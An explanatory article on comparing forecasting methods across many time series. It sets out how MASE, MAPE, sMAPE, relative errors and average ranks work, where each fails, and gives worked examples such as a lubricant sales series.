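# Mean absolute scaled error and average ranks for comparing forecasting methods across many time series

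## Comparing forecasts of series measured in different units

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) and the average rank are two ways of comparing forecasting methods across many time series. A retailer may need forecasts for thousands of products, and researchers usually want to test a new method on hundreds of series from energy, retail, health and other fields. These series come in different units and sizes, so an error of ten may be trivial on one and serious on another, and an average of the raw errors means little. MASE divides a method's error on each series by the typical error of a simple forecast on the same series. The average rank ignores the size of the errors. It ranks the methods on each series from most to least accurate, then averages each method's ranks across the series.

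Hyndman and Koehler (2006) introduced MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. In the same paper, they rejected ranks, which two large forecasting competitions had used, because a rank depends on the number of methods compared and does not show the size of the errors. Twenty years later, researchers still use both measures, often together, although the two can lead to different choices of the best method. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) describe such conflicts in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* and argue that the scaled average is more trustworthy when they occur.

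### Series, forecasts and errors

A series is one variable recorded at regular intervals, such as the monthly sales of one product. Its value at time $t$ is $y_t$. To test a forecasting method, an evaluator splits the series at some time $T$. The method uses only the training period, $y_1, \dots, y_T$, to forecast the test period, $y_{T+1}, \dots, y_{T+H}$. The horizon $H$ is how many steps ahead the forecasts extend; for hourly electricity demand, it might be 168, which is one week. The forecast of $y_{T+h}$ made at time $T$ is $\hat{y}_{T+h}$.

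The training and test periods must stay strictly separate. The teaching slides *Forecast Quality* (2026) point out that a model with enough parameters can fit any training period perfectly and still forecast badly. Forecast accuracy can therefore be measured only on the test period.

The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast, $e_{T+h} = y_{T+h} - \hat{y}_{T+h}$. Some forecasters subtract the other way round, which changes the sign and nothing else. The mean absolute error (MAE) ignores the sign and averages the size of the errors over the test period:

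$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} |y_{T+h} - \hat{y}_{T+h}|$$

The mean absolute error is in the units of the series, such as dollars, litres or boxes. An evaluator can also use rolling-origin evaluation, which moves the split between training and test data forward through the series, repeats the forecast each time, and averages the error over the test periods.

Two simple forecasts appear throughout the subject. The naive forecast repeats the last observed value for every future step, $\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_T$. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, so the forecast for next January is last January's value. If a season has $m$ observations (12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern, 7 for daily data with a weekly one), this forecast is $\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_{T+h-m}$ for $h \le m$. For longer horizons, the last observed season repeats.

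These simple forecasts can be hard to beat. If a series is a random walk, meaning that each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise, the naive forecast is in theory the best available. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, note that any method that seems to beat it on such a series has done so by chance. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites a finding that, across several businesses, half of the forecasts were no better than the naive one. Evaluators therefore use these forecasts as baselines, the simple methods against which they measure others.

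### How the largest series decides the average

An MAE is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the series. The chapter *Error measures*, from the same textbook, gives the example of an MAE of 15, which is excellent if average demand is about 2,000 but poor if it is 30. This doesn't matter when comparing methods on a single series, because all the errors are in the same units and the smallest MAE is best, but it becomes a problem when comparing methods across several series.

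Suppose a shop sells one product by the dozen and another by the thousand, and compares the naive forecast with a second method, Q, over three months.

| | Slow seller | Fast seller |
|---|---|---|
| Last training value | 22 | 5,100 |
| Actual sales in the test period | 23, 20, 22 | 5,220, 5,000, 5,180 |
| Naive forecasts | 22, 22, 22 | 5,100, 5,100, 5,100 |
| Forecasts of Q | 26, 24, 27 | 5,120, 5,090, 5,260 |
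| MAE of the naive forecast | 1 | 100 |
| MAE of Q | 4 | 90 |

Q's MAE is four times the naive forecast's on the slow seller (4 against 1) and 10% lower on the fast seller (90 against 100). The plain average of the two MAEs is 47 for Q and 50.5 for the naive forecast, so Q ranks first. Q would still have the lower average with any MAE below 11 on the slow seller, because that series has almost no effect on the comparison.

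The ranking also depends on the unit of measurement. If the shop records the fast seller in thousands of units, the two MAEs on that series become 0.100 and 0.090, the averages become 0.55 and 2.045, and the naive forecast has a much lower average error, even though the forecasts themselves have not changed.

The M-competition, a 1982 contest, compared forecasting methods on 1,001 series. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) recounts how Zellner declared a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Chatfield then showed that five series dominated the RMSE rankings and the other 996 had little influence. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) came to much the same conclusion about the mean squared error and attributed it to scale. The mean absolute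 error (MAE) also gives more weight to series with larger errors, but squaring makes the problem worse, because a series with errors a hundred times larger then gets ten thousand times the weight.

Armstrong and Collopy also tested how consistently each error measure ranked forecasting methods from one sample of series to the next. They took five small sets of M-competition series, ranked 11 to 13 methods on each, and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order every time, and 0 would mean no relation. Over four such tests, the average correlation was 0.20 for the RMSE, 0.50 for the mean absolute percentage error, and 0.70 for a simple count of how often each method beat the naive forecast. Some of the RMSE's inconsistency must come from squaring the errors, so the gap does not isolate the effect of differing units. The result is still a reason for caution about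 a measure that was widely used. In a survey of 145 forecasting experts a decade earlier, practitioners had chosen the RMSE more often than any other measure, and academics favoured it even more strongly.

A raw average is appropriate when all the series share a scale. It can also be appropriate when the large series matter most, as they may for a firm whose revenue comes from a few products. Hewamalage and colleagues consider it a valid objective to let the large series dominate in that case. The firm should still choose its units deliberately, since measuring sales in boxes or in dollars can give different answers. A researcher who wants to know which method is good in general, across unrelated series, can't justify a raw average this way.

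### Making errors comparable and combining them

Comparing forecasting methods overall across many series requires two decisions, which people often treat as one. The first is how to make the errors on different series comparable, and the second is how to combine the resulting numbers across the series.

For the first there are three main options, all of which make the units cancel:

- **Percentages** divide each error by the actual value. A forecast of 10 against actual sales of 8 is 25% out. The average of these is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE).
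- **Ratios** divide by the error of a baseline on the same forecasts. In an example of Armstrong and Collopy, the actual value is 115, the method forecasts 120 and the naive forecast is 105, which makes the ratio 5/10, or 0.5. Dividing whole MAEs in this way gives the relative MAE. For Q in the shop it is 4 on the slow seller and 0.9 on the fast one.
- **Scaling** divides by a number taken from the training period. For MASE that number is the MAE of one-step naive (or seasonal naive) forecasts there.

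The second decision is how to combine the values from all the series. The arithmetic mean is their sum divided by how many there are. The geometric mean is the $N$-th root of the product of $N$ values, so a ratio of 2 on one series and ½ on another average to 1, whereas their arithmetic mean is 1.25. The median is the middle value when the values are sorted. A method's average rank is the arithmetic mean of its places (first, second and so on) in each series, and uses only the order of the methods.

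The choice can matter a lot. If the shop has three more products, with relative MAEs for Q of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the five ratios are 4, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6.

| Way of combining | Result for Q | Method ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.36 | Naive |
| Geometric mean | 0.98 | Q, barely |
| Median | 0.7 | Q |
| Average rank | 1.2, against 1.8 for naive | Q |

Every row uses the same errors and the same measure, but the one bad series counts for more in some rows than in others. In the arithmetic mean, it outweighs four good ones. In the median and the rank, it counts as one loss, and it would still count as one loss if the ratio were 400. Corani and colleagues state the difference exactly for two methods without ties. If the second method's score is subtracted from the first's on each series, the first method has the lower mean score when the average difference is negative, and the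 better mean rank when more than half of the differences are negative, which is a condition on their median. The two criteria can therefore favor different methods when a few large differences pull the mean away from the median.

Any error measure can be used with any way of combining the errors, because the two are chosen separately. The older abbreviations reflect both choices. MAPE is the mean of absolute percentage errors and MdAPE is their median, while GMRAE and MdRAE are the geometric mean and the median of relative absolute errors.

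The rankings that Armstrong and Collopy published for 11 methods, one year ahead, give a rough idea of how much the choice of error measure and the choice of summary matter. With medians throughout, percentage errors and relative errors ranked the methods in almost unrelated orders on 18 series (a correlation of 0.06) and in nearly the same order on 90 (0.96). With relative errors throughout, rankings by the geometric mean and the median agreed fairly well on 18 series and very well on 90. But rankings by the number of wins over the naive forecast had a correlation of only 0.46 with rankings by the geometric mean, on both 18 and 90 series. Correlations over 11 methods are imprecise, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but using more series brought the two error measures into closer agreement without doing the same for win counts and geometric means.

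Researchers can use MASE to answer the first question and the average rank to answer the second, and recent benchmarks combine them. In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) compute each model's MASE on 100 forecasting tasks, then summarise the same results with a win rate and a skill score. The win rate is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, with a tie counting as half. The skill score is one minus the geometric mean of the model's errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) likewise takes one MASE ratio per dataset and reports the geometric mean first and the average rank as a complement. The win rate and skill score also work with other measures, and *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) applies them to the total absolute error divided by the total of the actual values. According to *ModelRadar*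 (2025), the standard practice is still to take a plain average of the loss over all series, and that framework adds a count of wins and losses.

Scaling can change the ranks of methods only if errors are averaged across series before ranking. Within a single series, MASE divides every method's MAE by the same number, so MAE and MASE produce identical ranks. But a benchmark task usually holds many series. Shchur and colleagues average MASE over all the series in a task before they compare models, so the scaling determines how much each series weighs in that average. Ranks or win rates over tasks therefore also depend on the scaling.

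### Kinds of evidence

Algebra is enough to work out what happens to MASE when a denominator is close to zero, or whether a change of baseline can reorder the methods, and statistical theory shows how far apart average ranks can be by chance. It is harder to tell which criterion picks the better method, because with real data nobody knows which method is better. Researchers can therefore test the criteria on simulated data, where the correct answer is known. Corani and colleagues, for instance, drew 100,000 test sets from a known distribution and checked whether each criterion favored the true model over a slightly wrong one. The drawback is that real series are messier than simulated ones.

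Forecasting competitions such as the M-competition test many methods on the same real series, so their results show how often the criteria disagree in practice and on what sort of data. Public benchmarks do the same for recent pretrained models, which forecast series they were not trained on. New models keep being added to these benchmarks, and each addition can change an existing model's win rate even though its forecasts stay the same.

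## Why percentage errors and error ratios fail near zero

Percentages are the most familiar way to put errors from different series on one scale. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was the main measure of the M-competition, and Vanegas Arias, Lensu and Ruiz Palacios, in *A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling*, still call it the most widely used measure of its kind, because it is simple and easy to interpret. Its formula is:

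$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{|y_{T+h} - \hat{y}_{T+h}|}{|y_{T+h}|}$$

Percentage errors divide by the actual value, so they are undefined when that value is zero and can become very large when it is close to zero. Ratios of a method's error to a baseline's error have a similar problem because the baseline's error can also be zero.

### Zeros and small values

Suppose a product sells nothing in a month. If the forecast was 3, the percentage error is 3/0, which is infinite. If the forecast was also zero, it is 0/0, which is undefined. One such month makes the MAPE of the whole series useless, along with any average that includes it. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares Google's pretrained model TimesFM-3 with classical methods on simulated data, including intermittent series, which have many zeros. All of its intermittent series contain zeros, so none has a MAPE. The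 MAPE comparison therefore leaves them out, even though the error measures disagree most on them.

The problem is harder to notice when actual values are small but not zero, because the calculation still produces a number. In *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), an error of 1 is 200% of an actual value of 0.5 but 0.5% of an actual value of 200. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses bicycle hire in Seoul as an example, where an error of about 14 bicycles is 2% in an hour with 700 hires and 200% in an hour with 7. The quiet hours therefore dominate the MAPE, even though the error may matter little then.

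Ordinary sales data have this problem even when zeros are rare. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, studied 6,882 monthly observations of 412 products from a consumer goods manufacturer. Percentage errors above 100% were common, often just because sales were low that month. The mean of such skewed errors is unstable, and a reliable estimate can require a very large sample. A change to the forecasts can also improve the median percentage error but worsen the mean, as several studies found when experts adjusted statistical forecasts by hand.

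A common workaround is to leave out actual values near zero. *AirQualityBench* (2026), a benchmark for air pollution forecasts, drops those below 0.1 before it computes MAPE. This keeps the result finite, but a method can then forecast heavy pollution on a clean day without raising its MAPE. Changing the unit of measurement also changes which values fall below the cutoff.

Percentage errors also require a scale with a meaningful zero, as Armstrong and Collopy point out. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales don't have one. If the actual temperature is 10°C and the forecast is 12°C, the error is 20%. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 50°F and 53.6°F, and the error is 7.2%.

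### Why low forecasts score well

When the actual value is positive, a forecast of zero is off by 100%, and a forecast between zero and the actual value is off by less. The percentage error of a forecast that is too high has no upper limit. Armstrong noted in 1985 that MAPE therefore favors low forecasts.

MAPE is biased towards low forecasts. A forecaster has to choose a number before knowing the actual value, and a low forecast reduces the error when the actual value turns out to be small, which is when an error of a given size counts for most. The bias is easy to miss because, for any one actual value, MAPE treats equal errors equally. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 are both 10% out.

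Davydenko and Fildes repeat an example from Kolassa and Schütz in which the values are spread evenly between 10 and 50. The central forecast is 30, yet 22 has a better MAPE. The expected percentage error of a forecast $f$, written as a fraction, is

$$\frac{1}{40}\left[\int_{10}^{f}\frac{f-y}{y}\,dy + \int_{f}^{50}\frac{y-f}{y}\,dy\right] = \frac{60 - 2f + f\ln(f^2/500)}{40}$$

The derivative is $\ln(f^2/500)/40$, which is zero when $f = \sqrt{500}$, or about 22.4.

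| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 11.6 | 38.2% |
| 30 | 10.0 | 44.1% |

According to *MAPE and Beyond*, the median of the possible outcomes minimizes the expected absolute error, whereas a weighted median, in which each outcome $y$ has weight $1/y$, minimizes the expected percentage error. Small outcomes get large weights and lower the forecast, and this effect can be strong when the data are skewed. Modern Forecasting's *Are you sure you’re precise?* cites Kolassa's result that for log-normal data, meaning data whose logarithms follow a normal distribution, the best forecast under MAPE is the mode, the most likely single value. If the logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, the mode is only 37% of the median, so a planner who stocked that amount would run out most of the time.

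The choice between MAPE and MASE can change which method ranks first. On one of the simulated processes in *Foundation or Formula?*, the seasonal naive forecast had the lowest MAPE, at 2.36, ahead of TimesFM-3 at 2.80 and AutoARIMA, an automatically fitted statistical model, at 2.86. On the same process, AutoARIMA had the lowest MASE for all but the shortest series. The paper attributes the change to MAPE's unequal treatment of high and low forecasts. That is plausible, but the two measures also weight the observations differently, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

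Not everyone thinks the bias matters in practice. Patrick Bower, a supply chain manager writing in Foresight (2025), a journal for business forecasters, calls it a myth that people shade their forecasts to exploit an accuracy measure. About 20 years earlier, he had led a consulting team that examined demand forecasts at a number of businesses. All of them forecast too high, whatever measure they used, mainly because sales and marketing staff believed in their own plans. He suspects that few of those staff know how the measures are calculated. This is one practitioner's experience, but it is a fair objection to the idea that people game the formula. The objection doesn't apply when software chooses the forecast, because a program that picks the model with the lowest MAPE will tend to pick low forecasts whether or not anyone at the firm understands why.

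### The symmetric version and its variants

The symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) was meant to remove this bias by dividing the error by the average of the actual value and the forecast. *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, compares several versions. Armstrong proposed the first in 1985 as the "adjusted MAPE", and Flores halved it in 1986. In 1993 Makridakis proposed Armstrong's measure with an absolute value around the denominator and called it sMAPE. Chen and Yang took the absolute values of the actual value and the forecast separately in 2004. If nothing is negative, the versions give the same result, apart from Flores's factor of two. They differ widely when the actual value or the forecast is negative, as when a stock returns 1% and the forecast was −2%.

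| Version | Error divided by | Possible range | Actual 1, forecast −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | Half the sum of actual and forecast | No limit either way | −600% |
| Flores | The sum of actual and forecast | No limit either way | −300% |
| Makridakis | The absolute value of half the sum | Zero upward, no limit | 600% |
| Chen and Yang | Half the sum of the two absolute values | 0 to 200% | 200% |

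A measure of error size should never be negative. A negative score also lowers the average, so a terrible forecast improves the overall result. Armstrong gave the range of the first version as 0 to 200, presumably without considering negative values. The M3-competition, a later contest, also used that version. Its data were all positive, but some of the forecasts were negative. Hyndman could not reproduce the published scores with any of the definitions.

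The last version in the table is the most sensible, but it still fails at zero. If the actual value and the forecast are both zero, the score is 0/0. If only the actual value is zero, the error is $\hat{y}$ and the denominator is $\hat{y}/2$, so every positive forecast scores 200%, whether it is 0.1 boxes or 100 boxes.

Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, finds that if an intermittent demand series has enough zeros, the best forecast under sMAPE is zero, which is typically useless. Suppose that 60% of the actual values are zero and that the evaluator counts 0/0 as an error of 0%. Forecasting zero every time gives an error of 0% on those periods and 200% on the rest, an average of 80%. Any positive forecast has an error of 200% on every zero, so its average is at least 120%, however well it does elsewhere. Kolassa also finds that sMAPE always rewards whole-number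 forecasts when the data are counts, even though the average demand for a spare part may well be a fraction.

sMAPE isn't symmetric in the ordinary sense either. With an actual value of 100, a forecast of 150 scores 50/125, or 40%, and a forecast of 50 scores 50/75, or 67%. Goodwin and Lawton made this objection in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* (1999), and showed that the gap is widest for large errors. They also found cases in which the score falls as the error grows. Negative forecasts can produce such cases under Makridakis's version. With an actual value of 100, a forecast of −200 scores 600%, and a forecast of −1,000 scores only 244%.

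sMAPE treats doubling and halving equally. For an actual value of 100, forecasts of 200 and 50 both score 67%. Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi, in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, argue that this is closer to what Armstrong had in mind, since a positive quantity can only fall to zero but can rise without limit. sMAPE also reduces the downward pull in some cases. For values spread evenly between 10 and 50, the best forecast under sMAPE is about 30.5, almost exactly the midpoint. Chen and colleagues also count the upper limit of 200% as an advantage, because no single error can dominate the average.

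Opinion is mostly against sMAPE. An INSEAD working paper, *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, preferred it, together with the mean squared error, for reporting the results of a single method. But the Institute of Business Forecasting's reply to a reader, *best mape formula to use for forecasting* (2018), objects that a forecast error should be measured from the actual value, not from its average with the forecast. Hyndman sees little point in sMAPE beyond comparison with old M3 results, and Kolassa considers it "either unnecessary or dangerous".

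People continue to modify sMAPE. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) uses it because stakeholders find percentages easy to understand, but changes the denominator, using a constant of 0.1, because both of its datasets have values near zero. In a 2025 special feature in *Foresight*, Slawek Smyl proposed another variant for series with many zeros, and Kolassa replied that people should simulate how any error measure behaves before relying on it.

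### Dividing by a baseline's error

The relative absolute error leaves the actual value out of the denominator and puts the baseline's error at the same moment there instead:

$$r_{T+h} = \frac{|y_{T+h} - \hat{y}_{T+h}|}{|y_{T+h} - \hat{y}^{\,b}_{T+h}|}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\,b}$ is the baseline forecast, usually the naive one. The ratio doesn't require the series to have a meaningful zero. It also adjusts for how hard a series is to forecast, since the baseline does badly too when the series changes a lot. Armstrong and Collopy recommended the geometric mean of these ratios (GMRAE) for tuning a model, and their median (MdRAE) for choosing between methods when there are few series. With more series, they preferred the median percentage error. Fildes, also in 1992, recommended the geometric mean and the median percentage error.

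When the baseline forecast is exactly right, its error is zero, so the ratio is infinite, or undefined if the other method is also exactly right. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) points out that this happens often with the naive baseline when demand is intermittent. Whenever one month without sales follows another, the naive forecast of zero is exactly right.

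Relative errors, which divide a method's error by the baseline's, are also unreliable when the baseline's error is close to zero. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* notes that relative errors have an undefined mean and infinite variance. For example, if the two errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, their ratio has a Cauchy distribution, which puts so much probability on extreme values that it has no mean. Averaging more of these ratios therefore does not bring the result closer to a fixed number.

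The median and the geometric mean are meant to limit the effect of extreme error ratios. The median does this as long as the baseline isn't exactly right too often. The geometric mean, however, becomes infinite if any ratio is infinite, and zero if the method makes a single perfect forecast. It also gives very small errors too much weight. If a method's error on one of ten forecasts shrinks from 1 to 0.001, the geometric mean roughly halves, although nobody using the forecasts would notice the difference.

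Davydenko and Fildes give an example in which the GMRAE favors one of two methods with equal mean squared errors, even though no error is exactly zero. The errors of method A follow a heavy-tailed distribution (a $t$-distribution with three degrees of freedom), and those of method B follow a normal distribution with the same variance, 3. A's GMRAE against B is about 0.69 because A has many tiny errors and a few very large ones, and the geometric mean gives the tiny ones a lot of weight. The ratio of their mean absolute errors is about 0.80, so A is also better by that measure, but by a smaller margin.

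Armstrong and Collopy limited extreme error ratios by replacing any below 0.01 with 0.01 and any above 10 with 10. In their economic series, between 2.1% and 4.1% of the ratios fell outside those limits at a single horizon. When they added up each method's errors over the whole test period before dividing, the share dropped to 0.3% for annual series and 0.7% for quarterly ones. Limiting the ratios works, but the result can depend on the limits chosen.

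Chen and colleagues proposed a ratio that needs no limits. They divide the method's error by the sum of its own error and the baseline's, which always gives a number between 0 and 1, and they set the ratio to 0.5 when both errors are zero. If the method's error is 5 and the baseline's is 10, the ratio is 5/15, or one third. However, when the baseline is exactly right, any error by the method gives 1, whether it is 0.1 or 100. sMAPE loses information in the same way when the actual value is zero.

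### Three real series

Hyndman and Koehler tested the measures then in use on series N0472 from the M3-competition, the monthly log returns of Disney stock, and monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers. They applied four simple methods: the historical mean, the naive forecast, simple exponential smoothing (a weighted average that favors recent values) and Holt's method, which adds a trend. They calculated errors on both the data used for fitting and a later test period.

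Many of the results were infinite or undefined. The Disney and lubricant series both contain exact zeros, which rule out percentage errors. The Disney series also has negative values, which can make sMAPE negative in the version without absolute values. In N0472, some consecutive values are equal, so the naive forecast is exactly right at those points and any error relative to it has a zero denominator. Even comparing the naive forecast with itself, which should give a ratio of 1, gave 0/0. MASE was the only measure that worked for all three series, and its calculation for the lubricant sales is in the next section.

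The three series were chosen to make a point, so they can't show how often such failures happen. Hyndman and Koehler argue that the failures are common, since many series contain zeros, negative numbers or repeated values. Armstrong and Collopy had to limit some of their error ratios, which supports this claim. The three series also show only whether a measure gives a usable number, not whether MASE picks better methods than other measures do on series where they all work.

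### Where percentages still make sense

Most companies use MAPE, according to the Institute of Business Forecasting's surveys. One reason is that managers know roughly what an error of 8% means. Modern Forecasting argues that a MASE of 1.3 means nothing to most practitioners and that they probably won't use the measure. Hyndman, who helped to invent MASE, is still content with the original MAPE where it makes sense.

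MAPE makes most sense for series that stay far above zero, where its bias toward low forecasts almost disappears. The calculation for values between 10 and 50 works for any evenly spread values, and the best forecast under MAPE is the square root of the product of the lowest and highest values. For values between 900 and 1,100, that is 995, close to the central value of 1,000. A grid operator forecasting national electricity demand could use MAPE without much worry.

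Even then, a percentage can look better than it is. Chen and colleagues mention a stock price model whose error of 1.3% sounds excellent, although the price moved by about 1.2% on an average day. A firm can also mistake a rise in its MAPE for worse forecasting. Paul Goodwin recalls in Foresight a survey in which companies' average MAPE had risen from about 15% to 24% over two decades. Only 86 of 480 companies replied, and product ranges had grown in the meantime. More products can mean lower sales of each, which would raise the MAPE even if the forecasting had not become worse.

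Percentage errors and point-by-point error ratios are harder to use on a collection of unrelated series than on a single firm's main products, because the collection is likely to include some series with zeros, negative numbers or long runs of the same value. An evaluator must then drop those series or choose a workaround, and either choice can change which method ranks first.

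## How the mean absolute scaled error is calculated and where it fails

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) works on most series where percentage errors can't be used, because it divides by an average over the whole training period rather than by a single value or a single error.

### The formula

For a series without a seasonal pattern, the evaluator starts with the training period and asks how far off the naive forecast would have been one step ahead. The naive forecast of each value is the value before it, so the errors are just the changes from one period to the next. A training period of $T$ values has $T-1$ such changes, and their average size is the scale. MASE is the mean absolute error (MAE) over the test period divided by that scale:

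$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{s_1}, \qquad s_1 = \frac{|y_2 - y_1| + |y_3 - y_2| + \dots + |y_T - y_{T-1}|}{T-1}$$

For a seasonal series, the evaluator usually compares each value with the one a season earlier. If a season has $m$ observations, the denominator becomes

$$s_m = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-m}|$$

and MASE is the MAE divided by $s_m$. The number $m$ is the lag, and the first formula is the case $m = 1$.

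Suppose the shop with a slow-selling and a fast-selling product has four months of training data for each, and the MAEs are the same as in the earlier example.

| | Slow seller | Fast seller |
|---|---|---|
| Training values | 20, 23, 21, 22 | 4,980, 5,140, 5,020, 5,100 |
| Monthly changes | 3, 2, 1 | 160, 120, 80 |
| Scale | 2 | 120 |
| MASE of the naive forecast | 1/2 = 0.5 | 100/120 = 0.83 |
| MASE of Q | 4/2 = 2 | 90/120 = 0.75 |

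The average MASE is 0.67 for the naive forecast and 1.38 for Q, so the naive forecast does better. Q had the lower average raw error because the slow seller contributed little to that average. The slow seller has more influence on the average MASE, and Q's poor forecasts for it put Q behind.

### Changes of unit

MASE stays the same if the evaluator multiplies a series by a constant or adds one, as long as the forecasts change in the same way. Replace every value $y$ by $ay + b$ and every forecast $\hat{y}$ by $a\hat{y} + b$, where $a$ is not zero. Each test error becomes

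$$(ay_{T+h} + b) - (a\hat{y}_{T+h} + b) = a(y_{T+h} - \hat{y}_{T+h})$$

and each training difference becomes

$$(ay_t + b) - (ay_{t-m} + b) = a(y_t - y_{t-m})$$

The constant $b$ drops out of both. The MAE and the scale both grow by the factor $|a|$, which cancels in the ratio.

A shop gets the same MASE whether it records sales in units or in thousands. The MASE of a temperature forecast is also the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32, but the 32 cancels when one temperature is subtracted from another. An error of 2°C therefore becomes 3.6°F, a typical daily change of 4°C becomes 7.2°F, and the MASE is 0.5 on either scale.

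When a temperature series is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit, naive forecasts and simple averages convert in the same way, so their MASE stays the same. A model that takes logarithms, or treats the seasonal pattern as a percentage of the level, will produce Fahrenheit forecasts that don't match its Celsius forecasts after conversion, so its MASE changes.

### Why the scale comes from the training period

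The mean absolute scaled error divides by the naive forecast's mean absolute error (MAE) in the training period, which usually has many more observations than the test period. This scale is also the same at every horizon, so an evaluator can compare a method's errors one month ahead with its errors a year ahead. Dividing by the naive forecast's MAE in the test period instead gives the relative MAE, which is less reliable because test periods are often short. With only one test value, the denominator is a single error, which may be zero. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* points out that a ratio of two MAEs needs several forecasts of the same series, so it can't measure accuracy at a single horizon.

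Modern Forecasting argues that the changes between successive values are a better basis for a scale than the average level of the training data, because they are usually much more stable. Dividing by the average level would be simpler, but the level of many series changes over time. If sales grow steadily from 100 to 1,000, their average is a poor guide to current sales, but the typical monthly change may be much the same throughout.

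According to *Error measures*, forecasters often mistakenly calculate MASE with the naive error from the test period. The resulting measure is defensible, but it isn't MASE, and the two can differ a lot.

The benchmark in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) scores models on real series and on modified copies of them, and it uses the scale of the original history for every copy. If it recalculated the scale for each copy, a modification that made the history more variable would increase the denominator and lower the MASE, even if the forecasts were no better.

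### Thirty-six months of lubricant sales

The lubricant series that Hyndman and Koehler used is a good test, because most of its values are zero. Hyndman worked through it in an article for *Foresight* in 2006. The first 24 months are the training period, and the last 12 are the test period. The product sold in only 11 of the 36 months, seven in training and four in the test period:

| Period | Months with sales (containers sold) |
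|---|---|
| Training, months 1 to 24 | Month 2 (2), month 4 (1), month 6 (11), month 11 (2), month 13 (6), month 14 (3), month 20 (7) |
| Test, months 25 to 36 | Month 28 (3), month 29 (1), month 32 (1), month 34 (1) |

The 23 monthly changes in the training period add up to 58, so the scale is 58/23, or 2.52. The last training value is zero, so the naive forecast is zero for the whole test year. Its errors add up to 6, which gives an MAE of 0.5 and a MASE of 0.20.

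The other simple forecast is the historical mean. Training sales total 32, an average of 1.33 a month. Forecasting 1.33 every month gives an MAE of 1.11 and a MASE of 0.44. Both results are finite, whereas percentage errors are undefined in the eight test months without sales.

The single order of 11 strongly affects both figures. If it had been 1, the changes would add up to 38 and the scale would be 38/23, or 1.65. The naive forecast would then have a MASE of 0.30, even though its forecasts and the test data would be the same. The historical mean would be 0.92, and its MASE would be 0.49. One unusual month early in the training period can therefore make every method look more accurate two years later.

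### What a value of 1 means

A MASE below 1 does not always mean that a method beat the naive forecast over the test period. In the lubricant series, the historical mean has a MASE of 0.44, but the naive forecast has a MASE of 0.20 over the same months, so the historical mean's error is more than twice as large. Both values are low because sales varied much less in the test year than in the two years before. Many descriptions of MASE nevertheless treat 1 as the dividing line between better and worse than the naive forecast. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), for example, takes any value below 1 as evidence that a model beats the naive baseline.

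A MASE of 1 means that the test errors are as large, on average, as one-step naive errors were in the training period. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) points out that the seasonal naive forecast's MASE doesn't have to equal 1 either, because it compares the forecast's errors in the test period with its own past errors.

At long horizons the opposite problem is more common, and good forecasts score above 1. The numerator contains errors from forecasts many steps ahead, while the denominator contains only one-step errors, which are usually smaller. For a random walk the difference is easy to calculate. After $h$ steps, the error of the naive forecast is the sum of $h$ independent shocks. If these are normally distributed, its average size is $\sqrt{h}$ times that of one shock. With a long training period, the expected MASE of the naive forecast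 over $H$ steps is therefore close to

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sqrt{h}$$

| Steps forecast | Expected MASE of the naive forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.81 |
| 12 | 2.44 |
| 18 | 2.94 |

The naive forecast is the best possible one for a random walk, so no method can be expected to achieve a mean absolute scaled error below 2.44 over 12 steps, and a reader who took 1 as the standard would reject every method.

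Real data show the same tendency. *Error measures* cites a comparison by Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2011) in which competitive methods had a MASE of 1.38 on monthly data, 1.43 on quarterly data and 2.28 on yearly data. When Hyndman and Koehler applied MASE to the M3-competition, they took a value of 2 to mean simply that the errors were about twice as large as the one-step naive errors in the training data.

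A seasonal lag reduces the problem for the first season. With monthly data, the seasonal naive forecast for next March is the same whether it is made one month ahead or eleven. Its error is the difference between two values 12 months apart, like the differences in the denominator. If the series behaves as it did before, the seasonal naive forecast should have a MASE near 1 for horizons up to 12 months. Beyond 12 months, its error is the difference between values two years apart. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability* forecasts up to 18 months ahead, so the problem affects its last six months.

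Hyndman and Koehler suggested a more general remedy, which Hewamalage and colleagues later repeated. The evaluator can calculate the training errors of the naive forecast over the same horizon as the test forecasts. Without this change, values from datasets with different horizons are not comparable. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that it is more complicated to program and may make the result harder to interpret.

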